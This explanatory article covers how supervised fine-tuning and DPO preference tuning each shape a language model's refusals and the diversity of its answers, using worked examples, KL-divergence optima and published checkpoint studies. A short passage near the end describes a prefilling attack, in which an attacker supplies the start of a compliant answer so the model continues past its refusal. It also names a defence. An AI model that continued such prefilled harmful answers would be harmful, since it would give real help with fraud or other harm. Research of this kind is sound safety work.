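# How supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning each affect safety and output diversity in language models

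## The training stages and the claim about them

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train it on trillions of tokens of documents. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering people. Turning it into a chat assistant takes post-training, which usually runs in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Preference tuning then trains it on judgements that one answer is better than another. Developers of many recent open models add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

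During supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, a language model starts to decline dangerous requests, and its answers to open-ended questions become more alike. One account attributes most of the refusals to SFT and most of the loss of diversity to preference tuning.

### From base model to chat model

Two prompts illustrate the stages. The first is a request for a text message that will trick an elderly relative into giving away her bank password. The second, from *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026), is a request for a monster with a brief backstory for a game set underground.

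A base model treats either prompt as the start of a document to continue. After the scam request, it may write the message, add three more similar requests, or continue as a forum thread about fraud. It hardly ever refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports near-zero refusal in base checkpoints (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). After the monster request, the continuations vary widely. Some describe a usable monster, and some ignore the instruction.

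SFT trains the model on prompts paired with finished answers, raising the probability of those answers token by token. The answers come from people or from stronger models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully open version of this process, part of the Allen Institute for AI's post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The SFT data cover about 939,000 prompts, about 111,000 of them from safety and non-compliance sets. In such data, a request like the scam message is paired with a refusal. The sets also include harmless prompts, some of which closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything that mentions a password. A request like the monster prompt is usually paired with a single monster.

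In preference tuning, each prompt comes with two answers and a judgement of which is better. Lambert and colleagues sampled answers from their own SFT model and other models, then collected pairwise judgements. For the scam request, the better answer would be a refusal and the worse one a working scam. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to get such a refusal. The developers had the SFT model write it, using a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. For writing tasks, they sampled several responses, scored them with a reward model (a model that predicts how good a judge would find an answer) and built pairs from the scores.

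Open models usually learn from such pairs through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and measures the change against a frozen reference model, typically the SFT model. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), first trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards high scores. The Index developers defend using preference data for creative writing by arguing that a single example answer is rarely the only good one. Their argument is nearly the opposite of the concern that preference tuning narrows what a model writes.

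In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task and receives a fixed reward if a program confirms its answer. In *Tülu 3* the tasks are mathematics and precise formatting instructions. A program can't check responses to the scam request or the monster request, so any change in how the model handles them at this stage would be a side effect. Newer recipes limit this stage less strictly to tasks a program can check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) extended it to code and general chat in *Olmo 3*, a family of models from the same institute.

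*Olmo 3* matters here for another reason: its developers released a checkpoint after every stage, along with the data. Three routes lead out of one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly; both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and start reinforcement learning straight from the base model. The routes are less separate than they look, because the Instruct route begins its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

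Stage attribution means measuring the same property in a checkpoint from each training stage and assigning each stage its share of the total change. This is often impossible because most developers publish no intermediate checkpoints, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out. Many also now alternate between methods over several rounds, so no single model marks the end of SFT.

### What counts as safe

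This literature relies mainly on three measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to answer. The unsafe response rate is the share that receive a harmful answer. Samuel and colleagues call it the "attack success rate", and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related measure, the false acceptance rate. Over-refusal means declining a harmless prompt, such as a request for advice on warning an elderly relative about password scams.

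The refusal rate and the unsafe response rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts, refuses 80, gives real help with 12, and produces garbled or uselessly vague text for the other 8. Its refusal rate is 80% and its unsafe response rate is 12%. A base model may refuse nothing and still avoid a very high unsafe response rate, because many of its continuations wouldn't help someone do harm. Estimates of how much safety a training stage added can therefore differ depending on whether a study measures refusals or unsafe responses.

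Over-refusal also has to be measured, because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots each model's refusal of harmful prompts against its refusal of benign prompts, so that a shift towards general unhelpfulness is visible.

### What counts as diverse

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ across repeated samples from the same prompt. Samuel and colleagues gave the monster request ten times to a post-trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. All ten monsters were translucent child spirits, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith and a backstory about a lost child. Each was a usable answer, but a game designer who wanted ten ideas would have received about one.

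The names and sentences differed, though, and this is where measurement gets awkward. Suppose two models each answer the monster prompt five times:

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| A lost child's ghost weeps in the deepest cave. | The monster is a blind worm that eats rock. |
| The spirit of some missing boy haunts old tunnels. | The monster is a giant moth that eats light. |
| Pale mist drifts below, once a girl who vanished. | The monster is a clay knight that eats iron. |
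| Miners hear sobbing from an infant phantom beneath them. | The monster is a talking fungus that eats memory. |
| Down here wanders one dead toddler, glowing and mournful. | The monster is a frozen king that eats heat. |

Each column contains 45 words. Model A uses 43 different words and Model B only 21, so Model A is about twice as diverse by a count of distinct words. But Model A's answers all share one idea of what the monster is, while Model B's contain five. Model A therefore has more lexical diversity but less semantic diversity than Model B.

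Published measures track either wording or meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measure wording by counting distinct short word sequences and comparing the count with what random draws would give. For meaning, they turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and average the distance over all pairs of answers (ten pairs for five answers). An average near zero means the answers have nearly the same content. They also report the Vendi Score, an effective number of different answers. It is 1 when all the samples are identical and equals the number of samples when they have nothing in common. Samuel and colleagues use a benchmark that groups functionally equivalent answers and counts the groups, much as a reader could with the table above.

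The choice matters in practice, since Karouzos and colleagues found Model A's pattern in the post-trained *Olmo 3* models, and a study that counted only words could have missed the loss of diversity. A higher temperature, the sampling setting that gives less likely tokens a better chance, makes any model's output look more varied, so comparisons across stages need the same sampling settings throughout. Some of a base model's variety also consists of wrong answers, which are not worth preserving.

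### Two propositions

With these measures in hand, the claim splits into two.

- **The safety proposition:** of the total safety gain between the base model and the finished chat model, SFT accounts for most.
- **The diversity proposition:** of the total loss of output diversity over the same span, preference tuning accounts for most.

Both propositions would hold for a model with the following hypothetical results. The unsafe response rate is 50% in the base model, 10% after SFT and 5% after preference tuning, so 40 of the 45 points of improvement, or 89%, come from SFT. Ten responses to the monster prompt contain nine different monsters in the base model, eight after SFT and four after preference tuning, so four of the five lost monsters disappear during preference tuning.

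If only five different monsters remained after SFT, the safety proposition would be unaffected but the diversity proposition would be false. It is also easy to construct a case where only the safety proposition is false. Janiak and colleagues trained their SFT model on general instructions alone and added safety examples only in the preference data, so the safety gain in their pipeline had to come mostly from the preference stage, whatever happened to diversity. In real pipelines, a later stage can also undo part of an earlier one's effect, in which case it no longer makes sense to assign each stage a share of the total change. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO raised the unsafe response rate in both main *Olmo 3* routes.

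No published study seems to state both propositions together and test them. The claim combines separate findings. On safety, *How I Aligned Your Model* concludes that models largely acquire it "at the instruction-tuning stage". This is close to the safety proposition but not identical, because the instruction-tuned models that companies release have often been through preference tuning too. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, one of the models in that study, went through several rounds of both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. On diversity, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the loss of variety between answers to DPO in a pipeline built on the open model Mistral-7B. Other researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. In a review of earlier work, Karouzos and colleagues found the loss attributed to DPO in story-writing, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning.

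Janiak and colleagues come closest to a joint test, measuring safety and diversity for SFT and several preference methods side by side, but they do not ask which stage causes which change. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, divides the stages' roles differently, concluding that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* draws a contrast that sounds similar to the claim about diversity, but it concerns models' reasoning paths on mathematics and coding problems and does not address safety.

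### Stages and objectives

A team might measure its checkpoints and find that most of the variety disappeared during DPO. This finding supports a claim about a stage, which covers one step of one pipeline with particular preference pairs and a particular starting model. It does not establish the much stronger claim about the objective, that the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) removes variety whatever the data. Perhaps the team's judges happened to favour one style of answer, and other pairs under the same loss would have preserved the variety.

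The effect of a training stage depends on its data and on the model it starts from. Samuel and colleagues kept the standard DPO loss but changed the pairs so that the chosen answer was the one less like its neighbours, and the number of distinct answers rose. Lambert and colleagues removed the safety examples from their SFT data without changing the loss, and the model's safety score fell by 18 points. This suggests that a good part of the refusal behaviour comes from example refusals rather than from SFT itself. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) started from six versions of a model that differed only in the final stretch of pretraining. They refused at closely matched rates after SFT, but their refusal rates diverged after identical DPO training.

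Song (2026), in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, argues more generally that optimisation algorithms alone do not determine the direction of alignment, which also depends heavily on how developers construct the data. Song also holds that preference objectives tend to concentrate probability on a narrow set of favoured answers, so on this view the loss can also matter.

Most of the evidence on either proposition comes from released checkpoints that the researchers did not train themselves. This evidence can support little more than a claim about training stages, because the data and the objective change together from one checkpoint to the next. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* acknowledges this limit for its own comparisons. A general claim like "DPO reduces diversity" goes beyond such evidence because it attributes the effect to the objective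 alone.

Even the weaker claim is useful to developers, because variety matters for brainstorming, fiction, and methods that sample many answers and keep the best. If both propositions hold in a developer's pipeline, she can leave SFT and its refusals as they are and change the preference stage so that it stops favouring one kind of answer, probably with little loss of safety. If the safety proposition fails, the same change could weaken refusals that came from the preference stage. If the diversity proposition fails, a gentler preference stage has less variety to preserve, and she would have to restore some, as Samuel and colleagues do by returning to the base model for ideas that the finished model rarely produces. Whether either fix would work with another base model and other preference data depends on what the training losses themselves do.

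## What the two training objectives do to a distribution of answers

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

Suppose the monster prompt has only four answers, all equally good: a ghost, a worm, a moth and a clay knight. A model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of this distribution is the average of −log(probability), about 1.28 (all logarithms here are natural). Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of answers, here about 3.6 out of a possible 4.

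### SFT reproduces the spread of its data

SFT minimises the following loss, where π(y | x) is the model's probability of answer y to prompt x and E is the average over the training examples:

L(SFT) = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

An example answer to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the sum before averaging, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. If the training answers to a prompt come from a distribution p, the average loss splits into two parts:

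−E[ log π(y | x) ] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is the average of log(p/π) over answers drawn from the data. It is zero only when the model's distribution equals the data's. Because the average is over the data, the loss rises sharply when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that the data contain. If a tenth of the training answers are clay knights and the model gives knights a probability of one in a million, the average loss rises from about 1.3 to 2.3, even if the other three monsters are in the right proportions.

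So if the SFT answers contain the four monsters in proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is minimized when the model gives them exactly those probabilities, and the effective number of answers stays at 3.6. If one teacher wrote all the answers and always chose the ghost, the same loss would be minimized when the ghost has a probability of 1, and the effective number would fall to 1. If that teacher wrote only half of the answers and the other half kept the original proportions, the optimal probabilities would be 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, or about 2.5 effective answers.

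Real SFT datasets usually contain one answer per prompt, so a model that memorised them would give no variety on those prompts. Variety survives because the model generalises across similar prompts. If a hundred requests for fictional creatures have a hundred unrelated answers, the best prediction for the next such request is a spread-out distribution. The model also generalises an author's habits, so if one stronger model wrote most of the data, that model's habits carry over to new prompts.

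When data are limited, SFT can leave a model with more or less variety than the distribution the data came from. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. For the four monsters it is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Small samples tend to raise this probability, which means less variety. Ten answers drawn from this distribution will over-represent some monsters by luck, and a model that copied the sample's frequencies would have an expected collision probability of 0.37. But the model's starting point can raise or lower the probability. A model that began with more variety than the data, and has only partly learned them, will still have more variety than they do.

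Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability between data and model is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence. With a divergence of 0.01, the monster model's collision probability could be at most 0.40. The bound is no longer useful once the divergence reaches 1, and long answers can easily exceed that because small errors add up over many tokens.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's responses to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey respondents, and with enough data all four came close to a ratio of 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started on both sides of the human level (ratios from 0.74 to 1.64) and moved towards it. Plain SFT therefore made some models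 more varied, but this was the favourable case because the training answers came from many different people. By the same theorem, a model that closely fits a repetitive teacher will be about as repetitive as the teacher.

### The DPO loss and the optimum behind it

Write y⁺ for the chosen answer to prompt x and y⁻ for the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO with this loss:

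L(DPO) = −E[ log σ( r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) ) ], where r̂(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the reference model, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The implicit reward r̂ is positive for answers that have become more probable than under the reference model and negative for answers that have become less probable. The loss falls as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows.

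The gradient shows what a training step does:

∇L(DPO) = −β E[ σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) × ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ) ]

Moving against this gradient pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The factor in front sets the weight of each pair. At the start, the model equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, the weight drops to about 0.12, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

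The loss comes from an older objective, the one that PPO also pursues in preference tuning. Given a reward r(y) for each answer, the model should maximise

E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the averages now run over the model's own answers. The second term penalises the model for drifting from the reference, and β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues use the known solution to this problem, which takes only a few lines to derive. Define a new distribution

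q(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( q(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward cancels the reference model, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q)

Z does not depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so the optimum is where the divergence is zero, which means π = q. Each answer's optimal probability is therefore its reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

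DPO reaches this optimum without a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of judgement, in which a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ). This probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so the term β log Z cancels, leaving the DPO loss. DPO arrives at q if the judgements follow that model, the pairs cover all the answers, and training finds the minimum.

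The four monsters are equally good, so unbiased judges give them equal rewards. The factor exp(reward/β) is then the same for all four and cancels in the normalisation, so the optimum is the reference distribution, still with 3.6 effective answers. If judges slightly preferred the rare clay knight, the optimum would be more varied than the reference. With β = 0.1, if they chose the knight over each other monster about 53 or 54 times in 100, the optimal probabilities would be roughly 0.31, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.31, or 3.9 effective answers.

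The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimises forward KL, which makes the model cover everything in the data, while reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, KL(π ‖ q), which lets the model settle on one high-probability region and ignore the rest. This contrast is often used to argue that preference tuning must narrow the distribution of answers, but the direction of the KL divergence matters only when the model cannot represent the target distribution. Otherwise, both divergences have the same minimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a case where the model cannot represent the target, and a small β drives training towards a few valid outputs. This is a qualitative prediction about reinforcement learning, and it applies only loosely to DPO, which fits a classification loss to fixed pairs. The textbook itself uses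 the contrast to explain why reinforcement learning forgets *less* of what a model knew before.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. It also sets no target for answers that appear in no pair.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three answers that have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 under the reference model. The preference data contain one pair, with the first answer preferred to the second. A model that gives the three answers 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the chosen answer has become less likely and most of the probability is on the third answer, which nobody judged. The optimum for SFT on the chosen answer is 1, 0 and 0. The effective number of answers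 falls from 2.8 to 1.65 in this DPO solution and to 1 under SFT, so SFT narrows the distribution more in this example. A split of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 would also bring the DPO loss to zero. Which solution training reaches depends on the network and the optimiser.

The example also shows a limitation of the closed-form optimum. When every label in the data favours the same answer, the fitted preference is 100%, which corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. The loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. In practice, how far that probability falls depends on the length of training.

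Preference tuning can lower the probability of the chosen answer, an effect called likelihood displacement. It happens because a language model computes all its answers with the same weights. When the chosen and rejected answers share most of their words, lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one. If each answer had its own independent score, training on a pair would raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's, so the chosen answer could only become more likely.

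Yin and colleagues measured the average log-probability of several kinds of answer every 100 updates in three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Under SFT, the chosen answers became steadily more probable. Under DPO, all the tracked answers became less probable, the rejected ones fastest, and this also happened when DPO followed SFT. They describe the lost probability as moving to the answer that was already most likely, a pattern that Ren and Sutherland had named the squeezing effect.

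In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) give a different account of where the probability goes. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the chosen answer's, by a factor equal to the chosen probability divided by the rejected one. If both probabilities start at 0.12, the factor is 1. If the rejected one falls to 0.001 while the chosen one stays at 0.12, the factor is 120. Part of this difference comes from using raw probabilities, since the loss is always equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities. In their toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first and then lost it, while the two responses absent from the preference data gained. They expect the probability to spread at random over unseen answers. The problem was milder when the model itself had generated the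 answers in the preference pairs.

The two accounts imply opposite effects on diversity. Squeezing probability onto the top answer would leave fewer different monsters, while spreading it over unseen answers could add some, along with some nonsense. Displacement alone therefore does not establish that DPO reduces diversity.

Developers can also suppress displacement. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a length-normalised DPO loss plus an SFT term on the chosen answer. The chosen answers stayed close to their reference probability, and at least 96% of the growth in the reward gap came from lowering the probability of the rejected answers. This result comes from one model on financial-filing tasks with easily separated synthetic pairs. Yuan also reports that Razin and colleagues had found displacement harmful only when the probability moves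 to answers with the opposite meaning. They demonstrated this on refusal tasks, which is one reason to doubt that DPO alone teaches refusal well.

### Typicality bias

If the unbiased optimum leaves equally good answers alone, a general tendency to narrow needs another ingredient. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate it in the judges. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and a pretrained model's log-probability is a reasonable measure of how familiar a text is. So they write the reward as

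r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + a noise term that depends only on the prompt

where r_true is the answer's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias towards typical text. Substituting this into the closed-form optimum turns the extra reward into an extra power of the reference probability:

q(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y)/β )

When answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels, leaving the reference distribution raised to a power that is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. This makes likely answers even more likely relative to unlikely ones, much as a low sampling temperature does. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the bias as a tie-breaker that matters most when many answers are about equally useful, as in fiction or jokes.

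With α/β = 1, the exponent is 2. Squaring the four monsters' probabilities gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives new probabilities of about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The effective number falls from 3.6 to 2.9. Halving β with the same judges makes α/β = 2 and lowers the effective number to 2.4. The table compares these optima with those for SFT.

| Training | Ghost | Worm | Moth | Knight | Effective number |
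|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| SFT on all four, in the reference proportions | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| SFT, half the data from a teacher who always gives the ghost | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| SFT, all the data from that teacher | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Preference tuning, α/β = 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Preference tuning, α/β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
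| Preference tuning, α/β = 2 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| Preference tuning, α/β = 5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 1.6 |
| Preference tuning, α/β = −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the judges favour unusual answers, so the same loss makes the model's answers more varied than those of its reference model. Preference data built to increase diversity depend on this effect.

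*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive in real data using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and equal correctness, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with probabilities from one large base model and 0.65 with those from another, each with a margin of 0.07.

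This is decent evidence for the sign of α but not for its size in the formula. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is many times larger in magnitude for a long text. Dividing 0.57 by a typical β would therefore not give a usable exponent. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and the estimate would then count some of that helpfulness as bias.

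The exponent also applies to exact strings of text rather than to ideas, so the formula doesn't directly describe the variety that a reader notices. Suppose the ghost has a total probability of 0.6, divided equally among six wordings, while the worm has 0.4 in a single wording. Squaring each wording's probability gives a total of 0.06 for the ghost and 0.16 for the worm, so after normalisation the worm rises to 0.73. Sharpening always reduces the variety of wordings, but here it has also made the less common idea dominant. How much semantic diversity disappears depends on how the model's wordings cluster around its ideas, which the theory does not predict.

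### Preference collapse

A second line of theory starts from disagreement among raters and requires no bias towards typical text. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers, one of which a majority of raters prefers. If the majority is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, which correspond to a reward difference of log 4 under the Bradley–Terry model. The optimum divides that difference by β before exponentiating, which raises the odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the tuned model would produce the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

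Typical values of β reportedly lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β lies between 10 and 100. A 55% majority becomes 88% at β = 0.1 and a near certainty at β = 0.01. If people only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the other could almost never appear.

Rafailov and colleagues presented the KL term as a safeguard that maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the same point formally, showing that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, then so does the optimum. But that probability can be as small as one in a million, and a designer who samples ten monsters almost certainly won't see an answer that rare.

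Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term, which combines a bonus for entropy with a penalty for answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Both have the same weight, β, so a small β lets the model move away from the reference but also makes the entropy bonus small. They propose separate weights. If a population's preferences split 80 to 20, an entropy weight of 1 would make the model's answers split 80 to 20 too, before any influence from the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts.

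The formula supports the second description, in which the reward narrows the distribution and the KL term limits the narrowing. Without the KL term, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-reward answer, even if only 51% of judges prefer it. As the KL weight β grows, the optimum returns to the reference distribution. But the practical complaint by Slocum and colleagues still holds, because the KL term has only a weak effect at the usual values of β.

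Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the case where minority preferences virtually vanish. Their argument concerns the reference model more than β, which they set to 1. They also assume that the reward model represents the raters perfectly and that training finds the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, the tuned model's odds between two answers are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If 70% of raters prefer the ghost and the reference model already favours it at 80 to 20, the tuned model produces it about 90% of the time. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the effect.

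Their standard is whether the model matches the raters, which is different from whether it keeps its variety. Suppose the reference model gives the worm 80% of the time and the ghost 20%, while 70% of raters prefer the ghost. The optimum is then about 63% worm and 37% ghost, which matches the raters poorly but is more even than either the raters or the reference. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B, a closer match also did not bring more variety. At β = 0.1, their corrected method brought the model closer to the reward model's preferences, with a divergence of 1.33 to 1.40 against 1.53 for standard training, but the entropy of its output was slightly lower, at 0.82 to 0.90 against 0.92.

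A forward KL penalty does not prevent collapse when one strategy is clearly best, even though the forward direction is what makes SFT cover its data. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The probability left for all other strategies is at most β times their share under the reference model, divided by the reward gap. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 and a reference share of 0.6, the limit is 6%. Under the usual reverse penalty, the remaining probability would be below 0.01%, so the forward direction weakens the concentration considerably. If two strategies tie for best, the bound gives no information. Skobelev and colleagues report that GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of rewards, finding that common settings produce concentrated optima under both directions of KL.

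All these results describe the optimum of an objective, whereas real preference tuning stops early and covers a tiny part of the possible answers. They also assume that differences in reward reflect opinions worth preserving, which Slocum and colleagues acknowledge is often wrong. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and much of that disagreement may be noise, which amplifying the majority would remove. If 80% of judges prefer a refusal in the bank-password scam example, a developer wants the model to refuse nearly always, so sharpening the distribution helps.

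### When each stage narrows

The mathematics shows when each stage will narrow a model. Preference tuning narrows it when the judges favour answers the model already tends to give, or when they consistently prefer one of several acceptable answers. A small β magnifies both effects. These conditions are common enough that it is reasonable to expect DPO to narrow a model by default, but a developer can change them by choosing different pairs, a different β or a different loss.

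Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the last approach in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*. They point out that pairs of a success and a failure give DPO no target for dividing probability among several successes. Their loss keeps the DPO form for those pairs and adds pairs of two successes, with a target probability ratio closer to 1 than the reference model's. For the four monsters, their default setting would set target probabilities of about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16, or 3.9 effective answers.

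SFT makes a model's answers less varied when the training answers are less varied than the model's own. This is also common, because a few strong models write much of the data. In the table, SFT with half its data from a monotonous teacher loses more variety than preference tuning with α/β = 1, and the losses alone don't determine which of these cases a real pipeline resembles. SFT is also a plausible source of refusals because it copies its teacher, and for the scam request the developer needs a teacher that always gives the same kind of answer.

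## How models learn to refuse from example answers

Developers add refusals to SFT data as ordinary examples that pair a harmful prompt with an answer declining it. A small number can be enough. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model built from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. After a first round of SFT on 291,223 general examples, the model refused only about 1–3% of 218 harmful test requests. After a much smaller second round with 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless or delicate requests, and 1,700 general examples, it refused 97.2%. The researchers read the six responses that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found that only one gave real harmful help.

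Both rounds of training used the same loss, so the difference came from the refusals in the data, much as it did in the *Tülu 3* experiment that left out safety examples.

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to produce such data in bulk. The pipeline removes the words that make English prompts harmful and translates the remaining templates into 44 languages. It then fills the gaps with harmful words to make harmful prompts, and with harmless words to make matching benign ones. The scam request, for example, could become a request for a text reminding an elderly relative to change her bank password. Another model writes the refusals and the helpful answers.

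### Why refusals are easy to imitate

Models can readily learn refusals by imitation because the example answers are similar. A hundred requests for help with fraud can all have answers that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't", whereas requests for fictional creatures call for varied answers. When answers to harmful prompts share an opening like this, their entropy is close to zero, at least for the opening words, and one rule fits nearly all the examples.

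The gradient explains why this is fast. A model gives every next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. SFT pushes up the logit of the correct token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.001 after the scam request, the push is 0.999. The push is about as strong after other harmful requests, and in the same direction, so the updates add up. After the first few words, the rest of a refusal is predictable English that a base model can already continue.

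The model also has to recognise which prompts call for a refusal. It probably learns much of this in pretraining, since the trillions of tokens it reads include plenty of text about fraud and weapons. In the multilingual experiments in *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety training helped almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in the languages it covered, which fits this explanation. But recognition is far from perfect. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a larger relative of the *Olmo 3* 7B models, gave unsafe answers to none of 200 harmful prompts in English but to 13.7% of the translated versions.

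One drawback of easy imitation is that a model can learn the class of harmful prompts too broadly and refuse harmless ones. Menezes and colleagues kept the refusal examples fixed and varied the share of general examples in the training mix from 10% to 60%. At 10%, the model refused every harmful test prompt but also 32.4% of the harmless ones. At 50%, it refused 87.5% of the harmful prompts and 5.9% of the harmless ones. They tested each setting on only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the fall in over-refusal is large.

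The other drawback is that much of what the model learns about refusing concerns the first few words of its answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer, such as "Step 1:", and lets the model continue. The model is then past the point where its training examples refused. Developers can reduce the problem with SFT examples that start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal.

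### Safety after each stage

In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) tested the first OLMo model on ToxiGen, a benchmark that measures how often a model writes toxic text. The toxic share was 81.4% for the base model, 14.4% after SFT and 1.7% after DPO. SFT accounted for 67.0 points of the 79.7 percentage-point drop, or 84%. These results are only indirect evidence about refusal, because a model can avoid toxic text without refusing anything.

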